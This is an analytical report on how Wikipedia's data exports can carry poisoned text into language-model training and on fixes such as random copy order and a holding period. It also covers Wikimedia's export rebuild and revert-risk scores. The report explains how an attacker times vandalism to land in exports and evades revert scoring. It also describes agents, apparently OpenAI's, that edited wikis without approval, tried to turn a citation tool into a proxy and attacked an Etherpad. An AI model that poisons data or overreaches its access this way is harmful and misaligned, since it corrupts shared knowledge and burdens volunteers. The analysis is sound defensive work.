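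Random order would still leave about 10% of edits exposed. This is not directly comparable with the 6.5% figure for exports without the fix, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate of what an attacker could achieve with imperfect predictions, while the 10% is an average that leaves out those pessimistic assumptions. A fairer baseline is the 32% of reverts that took more than an hour, since an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour. On that rough comparison, random order would cut the attacker's success to about a third of its previous level.

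This protection depends on the attacker not repeating the edit after each revert. Automated accounts could do that, although repeated vandalism of the same page is more likely to attract attention.

Random order would also protect small editions less unless Wikimedia slowed their exports. If it copied a small Wikipedia in two hours, the export would include an edit that lasted 2.5 hours, whatever the order. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend lengthening the copying period as well as randomising the order. English Wikipedia's export already took nearly a day, so the extra delay would mainly affect smaller editions, many of which were already more exposed.

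The researchers call their defences "low-overhead" but do not estimate what they would cost Wikimedia. Shuffling a list of pages is easy, but Wikimedia relies on the page order. It divides the full edit history into many files and puts the first and last page numbers in each file's name, so that engineers can see which pages to copy again if a job fails and users who need only certain pages can find the right file. Wikimedia could perhaps choose the page versions in random order, then sort them by page number before fetching the text. That would preserve the files' layout, but engineers would still have to build and test it on a very large system. The uncompressed edit history of English Wikipedia was already 14.4 terabytes in 2016.

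Wikimedia has reason to be cautious about such changes. According to the FAQ, it once went several years without regular English exports, and its engineers never want to repeat that. They chose a less efficient compression format partly because it lets them recover most of the work when a job crashes. In a proposal on Wikimedia's public task tracker to replace the export software, an engineer warned that the old exports would have to continue until the new ones had proved reliable, and that running both would be expensive. That project was much larger than randomising the page order, but the warning shows how a modest change could take considerable staff time.

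### Holding the export back for a day

The more thorough fix is to copy the pages as usual, wait, and correct the copy before publishing it. If a trusted editor reverts vandalism during the wait, Wikimedia applies the revert to the copy too.

Carlini and colleagues use the same record of reverts to calculate the benefit of a longer review. Editors make 50% of their eventual reverts within five minutes of an edit and 90% within a day. Extending the review from five minutes to a day would thus reduce the share of vandalism that survives from 50% to 10%.

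The five-minute starting point assumes an attacker who times edits better than the researchers did. With their margin of about an hour, 32% of the vandalism would survive without the fix. Waiting a day would cut this by a factor of about three. An attacker who would otherwise have planted 1,000 documents would be left with roughly 200 to 300, close to the threshold in the Souly experiments.

Wikimedia would have to decide whose reverts to trust. If it accepted changes from anyone, an attacker could use the waiting period to remove accurate text or undo an honest editor's correction. German Wikipedia already has suitable reviewers. Wikipedia's page review statistics (2024) list 22,025 established users there who can check other people's edits. Reviewers checked half of the edits by logged-out users within about 29 minutes and 90% within 15 hours and 23 minutes, but took more than three and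 a half days to reach 95%. A one-day wait would therefore catch most of what German reviewers ever catch, without giving them extra work.

Not all other editions have that many reviewers. English Wikipedia does not require this kind of approval for most articles, so Wikimedia would need some other rule for deciding whose reverts count. A small edition might have hardly anyone to revert edits. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could move to quiet articles or to languages with few moderators, where neither fix would work as well as the English averages suggest.

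Some of the necessary software exists. MediaWiki, the program that runs Wikipedia, has an export script, *dumpBackup.php*, with an option to export only "stable versions of pages". Wikimedia may not use this option for its public exports, and it would help only where reviewers had marked a version as stable. Pages with changes waiting for review would appear in an older form. On German Wikipedia, the pages with unreviewed changes in June 2024 had been waiting nearly 13 days on average.

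For most users, a day's delay would hardly matter, since new exports came out only about twice a month. A person reading Wikipedia offline would probably prefer the corrected text. The change would be less welcome to someone who wanted an exact record of the site at a given time, for example to study vandalism. Wikimedia could leave the full edit history alone and correct only the file of current articles, which is the one most people want. But it would then have to explain why the two did not match.

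Developers could also filter the text themselves, because Wikipedia's edit history is public. They can download an export, wait a few days and discard any text that editors have since reverted. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes signals that make this filtering easier for users of Wikimedia's commercial feed. One estimates how likely editors are to revert a revision. Another shows whether search engines may list the article, since they may not list articles less than 90 days old until a volunteer has checked them. Like LAION's optional checksums, these signals leave the choice to each developer, and they don't help people who use the ordinary export.

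Random order would take fewer resources and would not require Wikimedia to decide whom to trust. The one-day wait would protect better because it would work even if an attacker knew exactly when Wikimedia copied a page. With either fix, Wikimedia would be using its resources mainly for the benefit of developers and their users.

### Wikimedia's response to the warning

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia researchers about the weakness and later sent them the proposed fixes. They report that these researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper's release, and they thank Chris Albon, who was Wikimedia's director of machine learning, for discussions about datasets and defences. The warning thus reached people who understood it, but a research team does not necessarily control how the organisation produces its exports.

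The paper's 2024 revision says that the researchers had notified Wikipedia of the attacks and the proposed defences. It does not say whether Wikimedia adopted or rejected either fix, or whether it gave a reason for waiting.

No later public decision is known either. In June 2025, the talk page for Wikipedia's database downloads contained nothing about the weakness, but it directs questions to two technical mailing lists, where people could have discussed it. Organisations also often handle security problems privately, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence that Wikimedia refused to make a change. It may have made one without publicising it, postponed the question or decided that the risk was too small. By August 2026, Wikimedia had deprecated these exports in favour of a new set, so the 2022 measurements describe a system that it is retiring.

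Adoption rates for Wikimedia and LAION are hard to compare because researchers could do part of the work for the image datasets themselves, while only Wikimedia could change its export schedule. Wikimedia would also have had to maintain the change for as long as it published the exports. Fewer public signs of action at Wikimedia therefore do not show that it cared less about poisoning.

### What better timing cannot stop

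Both fixes protect only the export, and Wikipedia's text also reaches models in other ways. The Signpost noted in June 2025 that developers may obtain the text more often through larger collections, such as Common Crawl, than from Wikimedia's own files. A developer who used both sources could remove a malicious sentence from one copy and still train on it in the other.

Some AI systems also read Wikipedia while answering a question, so new text can affect them without training. In July 2026, Indicator reported on research by Hal Triedman, a former Wikimedia privacy engineer, and two colleagues, which found that AI research agents often relied on a few Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a whole topic. Adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages could make the agents recommend a product that did not exist. This attack works only while the text is online, so reverting the edit quickly helps,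 but the export schedule does not matter.

More basically, the fixes rely on somebody reverting the edit. The percentages above cover only vandalism that editors eventually noticed. An edit that looks legitimate can stay up for years and enter every export, regardless of the order in which Wikimedia copies the pages. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker might make a series of small changes that look valid to human reviewers but affect a model.

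Such an edit can be true. A volunteer group called Pro-Animal Wikipedians adds accurate, sourced information about animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and institutions. By 2026, it had made 125 edits to nearly 120 articles, including those on McDonald's and the African Development Bank. Unlike a vandal, the group wants its edits to survive review. Researchers used these edits to examine whether a small campaign could influence language models.

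They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what policy a supermarket chain had, and 90 unrelated questions about the same organisations. They then paired 36 of the group's additions with other sections of the same articles. Using Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, they compared how training on each section would change the model with the changes that would help it answer each question. If the topic made no difference, the group's additions should have made up about half of the most influential sections. They made up 68% of the top five for the animal welfare questions and about half for the unrelated questions.

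The researchers also trained a smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on 118 of the edited articles and 118 other Wikipedia articles, and estimated how removing each document would change its predictions. They repeated this with five different training orders. Each time, the ten most influential documents for the animal welfare questions were all articles the group had edited. For the other questions, about five of the ten were.

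Finally, they trained one copy of the small model on the animal welfare sections and another on the unrelated articles. On animal welfare text, the first copy had a perplexity of 8.4 and the second 12.4, compared with 11.9 for the original model. Lower perplexity is better, so training on the group's text helped the model predict similar text.

These results do not establish that the campaign changed any commercial model. In the second and third experiments, the comparison articles were mostly about unrelated subjects, so articles mentioning animal welfare were, unsurprisingly, more useful for predicting text about it. The first experiment had a better comparison, because both sections came from the same article, but its effect was smaller. All three measured influence on the model's predictions, and none tested whether a chatbot gave different advice or expressed different values.

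The scale was also unrealistic. The small model received its extra training on at most 236 documents, whereas a commercial model learns from trillions of tokens. The researchers argue, but did not test, that the effect would shrink by a factor of only two to five in a large model, partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and partly because the same facts appear elsewhere on the web. That repetition also makes it harder to attribute the effect to Wikipedia, since a model could have learned the same facts from news reports. A direct test would compare models trained on data that is identical except for the edits.

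The study illustrates why a timing fix would not help. The edits were accurate and intended to follow Wikipedia's rules, so a reviewer would have no obvious reason to remove them. Many people would not call them poisoning. A company could use the same method to add flattering but accurate details about its own products, and the export process could not distinguish that campaign from one that served the public.

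States can also influence Wikimedia's projects without vandalising anything. *Rosja zalewa Wikipedię. Potop kłamstw i dezinformacji* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, describes Russian material on Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's library of freely licensed media. It cites Marcin Żabiński, head of a Polish institute and member of a council that advises the foreign minister on disinformation, who said that a significant share of search results about Crimea came from Russian sources, including official state material. Examples included pictures of rallies in favour of joining Russia and of politicians signing documents.

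An individual file of this kind may be genuine, properly licensed and correctly labelled. The concern is that Russian institutions release such pictures in large numbers, while comparable Ukrainian pictures may be scarcer or carry restrictive licences. Training data drawn from the collection would then contain more of one side's account. However, the article gives no count of the files and no evidence that they changed a model's behaviour. Żabiński's claim is best read as a plausible warning from someone who works on Russian disinformation, and a systematic count could support or refute it.

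There is better evidence that people are trying to influence models through lasting content elsewhere on the web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines a network of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items. It concludes that the network is almost certainly meant to shape the answers of some language models. The network's operators don't need to guess when anyone will copy a page, because they control the sites and can leave the material up indefinitely. On Wikimedia's projects, contributors have to persuade other volunteers to keep their material. Those volunteers can correct a misleading caption or add missing pictures, but this takes knowledge of the subject and continuing work, which neither timing fix would provide.

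## Wikimedia's new export system, 2023 to 2026

Wikimedia announced no decision on either timing fix, but it replaced much of the software behind its exports. Between 2023 and 2026, its engineers built a system that keeps every version of every page in one central table and writes the export files from that table. They wanted exports that were complete and easier to maintain, and did not give poisoning as a reason. In early 2026, the old system was still producing the file of current article text, which is probably the one most developers use.

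### Why Wikimedia rebuilt its exports

According to Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker, engineers were discussing a "Dumps 2.0" at a developer summit in January 2016, seven years before Carlini and colleagues published their warning. The session's organisers thought the existing exports had been in use long enough and invited people to redesign the formats, contents and schedule from scratch.

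The old export system burdened Wikimedia. An older request on Wikimedia's tracker was for a whole team to look at the exports, partly because a single expert typically dealt with their problems. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Switch dumps 1.0 processes to use the analytics MariadB replicas*, a running export could also interfere with the live sites, so engineers planned to run the exports from separate copies of the databases.

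Wikimedia's parent task for the rebuild describes it as essential modernisation that would reduce maintenance. The task also mentions the "right to fork", the freedom of any group to copy a Wikimedia project and continue it elsewhere, which depends on usable exports. In 2025, as engineers prepared the new system for regular use, they also wrote in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* that the system would let them guarantee a level of service and switch off the old export of page text.

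Engineers did not publicly cite poisoning or model training as a reason for the design, the repair mechanism or the switch to the new files in 2026. The 2025 task also refers to sub-tasks that outsiders see only as "Restricted Task". Engineers could have discussed poisoning there, but those sub-tasks may concern something else.

Judging by the public evidence, Wikimedia paid for the rebuild because the old system's failures affected its own staff and people who relied on the exports. Wikimedia would bear much less of the harm from a poisoned export, so it could reasonably spend years working on missing data without working on poisoning.

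### From an edit to an export file

For each export, the old software went through the site page by page. The new system instead keeps a copy that it updates continually:

1. When someone saves an edit, MediaWiki sends a message to an event stream, a continuous feed of changes. Another program adds the text of the new version.
2. A scheduled job merges these messages into the central table, which has one row for each version of each page.
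3. Other jobs compare the table with copies of the live databases and arrange for the system to fetch anything missing or different.
4. An export job writes the table's contents to XML files, the format that users of the old exports already know.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* (2023) describes most of this as a proof of concept. Engineers left repairing missed messages for later, and in May 2023 they dropped "Realtime" from the project's title because exports did not strictly need to run in real time. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the test for an early version of the export job was whether its output for one small wiki matched the old system's.

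The repair mechanism followed in 2024. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* (2024) explains that the event stream could miss edits and that the old exports, which engineers had used to fill in earlier history, "frequently" skipped rows because of errors. The engineers designed a monthly check of the whole history and a daily check of the previous day's edits that leaves out roughly the last hour, because messages take about that long to arrive.

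The first full checks, in December 2024, showed why the table needed repairs. For English Wikipedia, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Tune Reconciliation mechanism to do historic runs (all revisions, all wikis)* (2024) lists about 9.7 million mismatches. About 8.7 million were versions that the table still held but the live database did not, mostly because editors had deleted the page. About 900,000 more were missing from the table. Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts, had a gap of 10.5 million versions, nearly all from March to September 2024.

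These repairs may help a little against poisoning. Volunteers usually delete spam pages, and a table that missed a deletion could carry the page into the next export. But engineers designed the checks to make the table match the live database, so a vandalised version counts as correct if the live database contains it. The stated aim of a "correct and complete copy" requires the full history to include vandalism. The file of current pages need not include it, but leaving out recent edits would have made that file differ from the old one, which engineers were using as their standard.

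The engineers considered who else would benefit from their work. One option was to repair only the export table, which needed no changes to MediaWiki. In their view, the main drawback was that search, research and other systems using the same events would each have to solve the problem again. They named only beneficiaries inside Wikimedia, and developers who download the exports were not part of that discussion.

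Some faults remained after the new system went into use. In early 2026, Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* listed duplicate rows, inconsistent page titles and doubts about the accuracy of the repairs. It also reported that researchers were losing time double-checking results. An engineer asked whether the system had been missing some or all page deletions since a recent change.

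### The switch in January 2026

At a meeting on 12 January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation decided to publish the new files alongside the old ones. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), Wikimedia also decided to end the mid-month exports and mark the old XML files as deprecated, meaning that users should move to the replacements. It planned to tell users that the new files were "more stable".

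Engineers stopped the mid-month jobs before announcing the change publicly. When the export due on 20 January did not start, someone asked why. An engineer confirmed the change and promised an announcement, but a newsletter for technical volunteers dated 26 January still did not mention it. One user complained that the change had broken several people's workflows, including their own. The engineer replied, "We should have announced it before removing, you are right."

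Another user, who ran maintenance programs on several wikis, relied on pages-articles, the file of current articles, templates and file descriptions, and could find no equivalent among the new files. The engineer answered that there was no plan to remove pages-articles from the old system, and that the deprecation covered only two kinds of file. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*, another bot operator complained, believing that Wikimedia had stopped producing the database tables the bot relied on. Wikimedia still produced them, but only on the 1st of each month.

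The position in early 2026, according to the engineers' replies, was as follows.

| File | Contents | Produced by | Status of the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| pages-meta-history | Every version of every page | Old and new systems | Deprecated |
| pages-meta-current | Current version of every page, including talk pages | Old and new systems | Deprecated |
| pages-articles | Current articles, templates and file descriptions | Old system only | Continuing, monthly |
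| SQL tables | Links, categories and other data about pages | Old system only | Continuing, monthly |

This may no longer hold. By August 2026, Wikimedia's download page described the old XML exports as deprecated without making an exception for pages-articles, even though engineers had opened a task in the winter to clarify that point. The wording may be careless, or Wikimedia may have changed its plans, since an engineer had predicted in 2025 that the article files would move to the new system "before long".

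The pages-articles file is the natural choice for training a language model because it holds the articles without the talk pages and old versions. Wikipedia's database download page also directs ordinary users to the file's "multistream" edition, which has the same content in a form that programs can open piece by piece. No survey establishes which file the common training datasets use. If most use pages-articles, the rebuild had not yet reached the people for whom poisoning matters most.

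Wikimedia changed its export schedule within about a week of deciding to, though it lost some goodwill among its users. Custom and users' expectations evidently did not make the schedule impossible to change, but a timing fix would have been harder, since adding a review period is much more difficult than cancelling a job.

### A file three times its normal size

An accident in September 2025 gives some idea of how closely people watch the old exports. On 2 September, Wikimedia built a multistream file of English Wikipedia that was about 75 gigabytes instead of the usual 25 or so. OloffTheMeta (2025) reported the problem two days later in *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size*.

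The old system writes this file in 69 parts and then joins them. The parts were sound, and the problem came from the joining job. It had stopped partway, apparently for lack of memory, and left an unfinished file. Each time the job restarted, it added the parts to the end of that file instead of beginning again.

A second volunteer, Broken Viking, noticed that the lists of checksums were wrong too. The MD5 list was only 476 bytes long, compared with 124 kilobytes in August. Broken Viking helps to distribute copies of the exports and always downloads the checksums first, and this routine check helped to expose the fault. But the volunteer guessed that 99% of users would not notice the file's size.

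An engineer replied on 12 September, called the checksum problem "pretty serious" and found the likely cause the same day. The first repair attempt failed because the system had recorded the job as complete. By 15 September, 11 days after the first report, the engineer had corrected that record, rebuilt the file and published it.

Wikimedia had moved the old export jobs to new infrastructure only two months before, so the delay may not be typical. Still, users had to tell the engineers that one of the best-known files on the server was three times too big. A poisoned export would be much harder to notice, because a few hundred altered sentences would barely change the size of a 25-gigabyte file and the checksums would still match.

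The engineers also depended on code that few of them knew well. The commands for joining the parts were more than ten years old, and the engineer who fixed the fault was reluctant to change them. The engineer mainly responsible for the old software still worked at Wikimedia, but on other projects. Adding a safeguard to the old system is also harder to justify because Wikimedia hopes to retire it.

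### Which version of a page the new files contain

For the new files, the timing weakness depends on how the export job chooses a version of each page. Wikimedia does not appear to have published a full account of this, but Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes a second table that holds only the current version of each page and serves as a step towards the export files. "Current" appears to mean the latest version the system has received, whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

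The tasks do not show whether all pages share one cut-off time. In an early design, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement an Airflow job that runs and publishes the XML dumps*, the export job waits until the central table is "ready", but the definition of "ready" is left for later. By February 2026, the central table was receiving new edits hourly and repairs daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Each new export carries a single date, and writing every file from one table would make a common cut-off easy, but neither fact proves that all pages share one.

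The tasks contain no mention of a holding period either. The 2023 plan capped the delay before publication at two days, but a defence against short-lived vandalism needs a minimum delay.

If the new files share a cut-off, copying pages in random order would make no difference, because any malicious edit in place at that moment would be included. An attacker would no longer have to estimate a separate time for each page, but would need all the edits in place at once, which volunteers would be more likely to notice. Without documentation or a new measurement, it is impossible to tell whether the easier timing would outweigh the greater chance of detection. A holding period would work in either case.

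Ending the mid-month exports leaves an attacker about 12 exports a year to target instead of 24. But a malicious edit that gets into one now stays in the newest available copy for a month. Previously, a fresh export of current pages would have replaced that copy within about 19 days.

### Choosing versions that have stood for a day

The new system does make a holding period easier to build. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider renaming columns and/or table to abide by the data modeling guidelines*, each row of the central table includes the time of the edit and a SHA-1 checksum of the page's content. The table has no column for reverts, but comparing checksums reveals many of them, because a full revert restores the exact content of an earlier version. The full-history export gives developers much the same information, so they could apply a holding period themselves. The engineers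 did not propose a holding period in their tasks, but the following rule would create one.

Let T be the cut-off time of the export, tᵢ the time at which someone saved version i, and d the waiting period, for example 24 hours. For each page, take the newest version for which

T − tᵢ ≥ d

and which nobody had reverted by time T. A version counts as reverted if the page had identical content at some point before it and again at some point after it.

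Suppose an article has not changed for a month when a vandal edits it an hour before the cut-off. An ordinary export would contain the vandal's text. The rule rejects that version because it is only an hour old, and takes the month-old one. If the cut-off came two days later, the vandal's version would be old enough, but the rule would still reject it because the checksums would show that an editor had since restored the earlier text.

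A one-day wait would catch about as much vandalism as the holding period that Carlini and colleagues proposed. A developer who wanted more protection could wait a week without affecting anyone else. The text would be slightly older, which hardly matters in a file that comes out monthly. The rule would miss the removal of a malicious sentence if an editor deleted it by hand and kept other recent changes, because the result would match no earlier version. It would also treat a vandal's revert of an honest correction like any other revert, unless the developer also checked who made it.

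Tools for some of this work already exist. The Community Data Science Collective's *mediawiki_dump_tools* (2026) includes a program that converts a full-history export into a table with one row per version and marks the versions that editors reverted. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets* describes a separate edit history that also marks reverted versions, so a developer might be able to identify them without comparing checksums. Both are intended for research and analysis.

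No published training pipeline is known to choose versions this way. The January 2026 edition of one ready-made dataset, described in *Wikipedia Monthly* (omarkamali, 2026), contained 56.3 million articles in 342 languages. Developers can load the dataset with one line of code, and the "latest" option always gives them the most recent export. They can also choose an older edition, but that would not remove short-lived vandalism.

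The main obstacle is the size of the full history, which is many terabytes for English Wikipedia. Wikimedia also limits each IP address to three download connections at a time. A large AI company could easily handle this, but a university group might not be able to, and anyone who used the simpler file would remain unprotected from poisoning.

If Wikimedia publishes only the full history, developers can protect themselves, but each would also have to repeat the same calculation at its own expense. Wikimedia already processes about 25 terabytes a day to keep its table of current pages up to date, so it could apply the rule once and publish the result for everyone.

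## What language-model training costs and pays Wikimedia

Whether Wikimedia would publish such a file depends partly on how much weight it gives to people who train models. AI companies add to its costs by straining its servers with automated traffic, and they also provide a small but growing part of its income. But Wikimedia puts readers and volunteer editors first in its plans, and it builds its tools for catching bad edits mainly for them.

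### Where training ranks among Wikimedia's purposes

Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024), in *Wikimedia data for AI*, reviewed the datasets that language researchers have made from Wikimedia's content. Two of the three worked at the Wikimedia Foundation and the third at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They wrote that AI's use of Wikimedia data had "largely been incidental to Wikimedia's mission and openness". Developers could train on the text because anyone could use it for any purpose. Wikimedia had published exports since at least 2005 and expected researchers to download them. It did not prepare the text for language models, so each research group wrote its own software to clean it.

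Johnson and colleagues wanted closer ties between Wikimedia and language researchers. They thought the two groups generally want the same thing from pretraining data, since better data makes better models, which Wikimedia's projects can then use. That reasoning would also support fixing poisoned exports, but none of their main recommendations concerns malicious text in them. They mainly recommended using more kinds of Wikimedia content, testing models on tasks that matter to editors, and developing small, open models for many languages.

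By 2026, Wikimedia was giving AI more attention in its planning. In its annual plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation promises to strengthen the protection of its infrastructure "from bot abuse" and to encourage reuse that "drives value back to Wikipedia, not just traffic away". It also wants more income from Wikimedia Enterprise, its paid data service. Protecting its own infrastructure is a different task from protecting the models that companies train on its text.

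The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides for internet engineers, presents reuse as a cycle in which visitors sustain the projects, other platforms take in the fresh content, and those platforms send visitors back. Reusers are supposed to credit Wikipedia and follow its rules for automated access.

Wikimedia's leaders have taken a similar position. Bernadette Meehan, who became chief executive in January 2026, told The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026) that the reuse strategy "must center open knowledge and the volunteers who create it". Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said that AI companies should "chip in and pay for [their] fair share of the cost", according to a news report on LexisNexis.

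On this view, developers owe Wikimedia credit and money. Wikimedia's leaders have hardly discussed in public what Wikimedia might owe developers. This does not show that they considered the poisoning fixes and rejected them, since they may never have heard of them.

### What automated traffic costs

In 2025, Wikimedia reported that bots had driven a 50% increase in its bandwidth use since 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Human traffic had fallen by 8%. A report on LexisNexis links this fall to search engines and chatbots that summarise information without sending people to the source.

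Fewer visits can cost Wikimedia money even though it sells no advertising, because it raises much of its income through banners on its pages. It also recruits editors from among its readers. If fewer people become editors, vandalism may stay up longer and more of it may end up in the exports. By reducing visits, AI products could weaken the moderation that keeps their own training data clean. This risk is plausible, but the traffic figures alone do not show that moderation has slowed.

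Model training accounts for only part of the automated traffic, and Wikimedia's figures do not separate it out. The 50% covers many kinds of bots, presumably including tools that fetch a page to answer one person's question. A developer can download an export once and train on it for months, which costs Wikimedia far less than crawling does.

Wikimedia therefore has a selfish reason to make its exports attractive. If a safer or cleaner export persuaded some developers to stop crawling, Wikimedia would share in the savings. But a poisoning fix would probably have little effect, because developers who crawl usually want fresher text, pictures or a simpler process, and a crawler can pick up vandalism too.

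### The OpenAI agents of 2026

Wikimedia's most detailed complaint about AI companies concerns agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. After reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Wikimedia searched its own records for similar activity. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, published the findings on 5 October 2026. She attributed the activity to agents that Wikimedia "believes" OpenAI operated. OpenAI did not answer Greig's questions for *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026), a report for the news site The Record.

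The agents had edited several wikis without the approval that Wikipedia's volunteers require for bots. Almost all of the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are pages for practising edits, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool. Wikimedia suspected that the agents were trying to use the tool as a proxy, to make requests to other websites appear to come from Wikimedia.

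Agents also tried and failed to compromise Wikimedia's public Etherpad, a shared note-taking tool, and to fetch data from other sites through it. Some left notes there about their tasks. Wikimedia found no evidence that the notes had led agents to coordinate or that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

The traffic caused more trouble than the edits. The agents made millions of requests, crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search Wikimedia's database of facts. Wikimedia thinks this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of that service in May. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (Novaknown, 2026) cites Wikimedia's incident report as saying that half of the outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia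 was unsure how much the agents had contributed to the outage and does not appear to have published a cost in dollars, so Novaknown's conclusion that Wikipedia's donors are paying OpenAI's bill goes further than the evidence.

Deckelmann said the extra activity was already adding costs "for servers and humans" and warned that overloaded systems can shut out human visitors (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). Greig reports that Wikimedia also complained that its employees increasingly have to clean up after agents.

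As far as anyone knows, none of this was data poisoning. Practice edits in a sandbox would probably not reach a model trained on the file of current articles, and the apparent aim was to reach other websites. But Wikimedia warned that agents might "make misleading edits at scale", which its volunteers and security staff would have to find and undo. An attacker who wanted to poison Wikipedia's text would need that ability. A backdoor might take thousands of edits, which one person could hardly hide but a large group of agents could spread over many accounts.

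The findings also show Wikimedia's priorities. When automated activity threatened its own sites, it investigated at its own expense, published a list of the edits and publicly demanded that AI companies make their agents easy to identify. It took no comparable public action on the export weakness, whose likely victims were outside Wikimedia.

### What Wikimedia Enterprise sells

Wikimedia Enterprise, announced in 2021, sells faster and more dependable access to Wikimedia's content to companies that use a lot of it. The text stays free for anyone to copy and reuse under its licence. Customers pay for capacity, support and contractual guarantees of service.

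It has three main products, each an API (an interface through which one program requests data from another). The Snapshot API provides whole projects as bulk downloads, the On-demand API returns the latest version of a single article, and the Realtime API sends out each change as it happens. A free account includes a new snapshot and up to 50,000 On-demand requests each month. Companies that want more data, or a continuous feed, negotiate a price.

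In January 2026, Wikimedia named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners but did not disclose the terms. Storyboard18's *Wikimedia signs AI partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft as it turns 25* also lists several smaller partners, including the search engine Ecosia and the AI companies Pleias and ProRata. In its review of 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise describes the Pleias partnership as support for "open, ethical AI training". Other customers may use the data to answer questions or improve search, so Enterprise's income is not all payment for training.

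The latest accounts cover the year to June 2025, before the January announcement. Wikimedia Enterprise reported revenue of $8.3 million, up 148% from $3.4 million the year before. Its costs were $4.4 million, including $2.1 million for staff and $478,000 for internet hosting. That left a profit of nearly $3.9 million, enough to repay everything Wikimedia had put into the service since January 2022 with $646,000 left over. Wikimedia Enterprise had 13 commercial customers at the end of the year, including organisations trialling the service and some that provide goods or services instead of money.

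In 2024–25, Enterprise brought in 4.0% of the Foundation's total revenue, which implies a total of about $207 million. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* calls such partnerships a chief source of the Foundation's revenue alongside donations, but at 4% they were a minor one, though the share may have risen since. Wikimedia limits the share to 30%, or about $62 million on the 2024–25 figures, so that most of its money continues to come from small donations.

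Wikimedia would receive most of this money whether or not it fixed its exports. P, the payment term in the inequality from the first section, includes only money that depends on the fix. If every customer would pay the same amount without the fix, P is zero, even though the customers are AI companies paying millions of dollars. P would rise above zero if a customer insisted on protection from poisoning before renewing a contract. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any customer has done that.

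### Whether Wikimedia is selling the fix

Enterprise offers data that could help a developer screen out vandalism. The most useful is the revert-risk score, which estimates how likely editors are to revert a version. The ordinary XML exports have no field for such a score. If Wikimedia provided the score only to paying customers, it would have a commercial reason to leave the free exports unprotected.

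However, Wikimedia also gives the scores away. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* describes a free dataset with one row for each of about 10.5 million articles in English and French. Each row includes the revert-risk score for that version of the article and information about the editor who made it. Two further scores estimate how much the article needs sources and how unreliable its existing sources are. The row also identifies the exact version, so a developer can later check Wikipedia's edit history to see whether someone reverted it.

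Other languages are available through the monthly snapshot that comes with a free account, which Wikimedia Enterprise describes as containing the same data.

| Source of Wikipedia text | Price | Languages | How current | Revert-risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XML export | Free | All | Monthly | No |
| Hugging Face dataset | Free | English and French | Copied in May 2026 | Yes |
| Snapshot API with a free account | Free | All that Enterprise supports | Monthly | Apparently yes |
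| Realtime API | Negotiated | All that Enterprise supports | Continuous | Yes |

Paying customers, then, mainly get speed and volume. Faster data makes the scores more necessary, because a feed that passes on edits within seconds will pass on vandalism before any volunteer has seen it. A developer who trains on a monthly copy needs speed much less and can wait for volunteers to review the edits.

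The free tier would be enough for a simple defence. A developer could download the Hugging Face dataset soon after an update, sort the articles by revert risk, and fetch the 50,000 riskiest again a week later. That is about 0.5% of the total and just within the free monthly allowance for On-demand requests. This would clear those articles of most of the vandalism that volunteers had removed during the week. The developer would not have to discard any of the articles, whereas users of image checksums can lose a large share of their pictures. No developer is publicly known to do this.

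The scores would catch few careful attackers. Researchers train such models on past reverts, so the models give high scores to edits that resemble the ones editors usually undo. A sourced, politely worded addition that favours one company would probably get a low score, as would accurate additions like those of Pro-Animal Wikipedians. An attacker can also use the free scores to learn which edits seem suspicious.

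More seriously, most people who build training sets never see the scores. Wikimedia Enterprise writes that most of them download an ordinary export, extract the text with their own software and lose the information about who made each edit and when. Hugging Face also hosts a ready-made collection of plain Wikipedia text, which Johnson and colleagues say was downloaded more than 100,000 times in August 2024. Price matters less to these users than habit, since they would have to know that the scores exist, choose a different file and decide how to use them.

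Enterprise may still have reduced the pressure on Wikimedia to fix its free exports. Large companies have the most influence over Wikimedia, and those that pay for a feed with scores have less reason to complain about the exports. University groups and small companies depend more on the exports but have less bargaining power. This is speculative, and a paying customer might still train on a free export for convenience.

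### What the dataset announcements promise

In April 2025, Wikimedia released a dataset of this type on Kaggle, Google's website for machine-learning data and competitions. It contained English and French articles divided into summaries, sections and tables of key facts. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Kaggle Dataset using Structured Contents Snapshot* (2025) recommends it for training models and describes the data as clean and ready to use. By May 2026, both this dataset and the one on Hugging Face had been updated with more features, such as article references.

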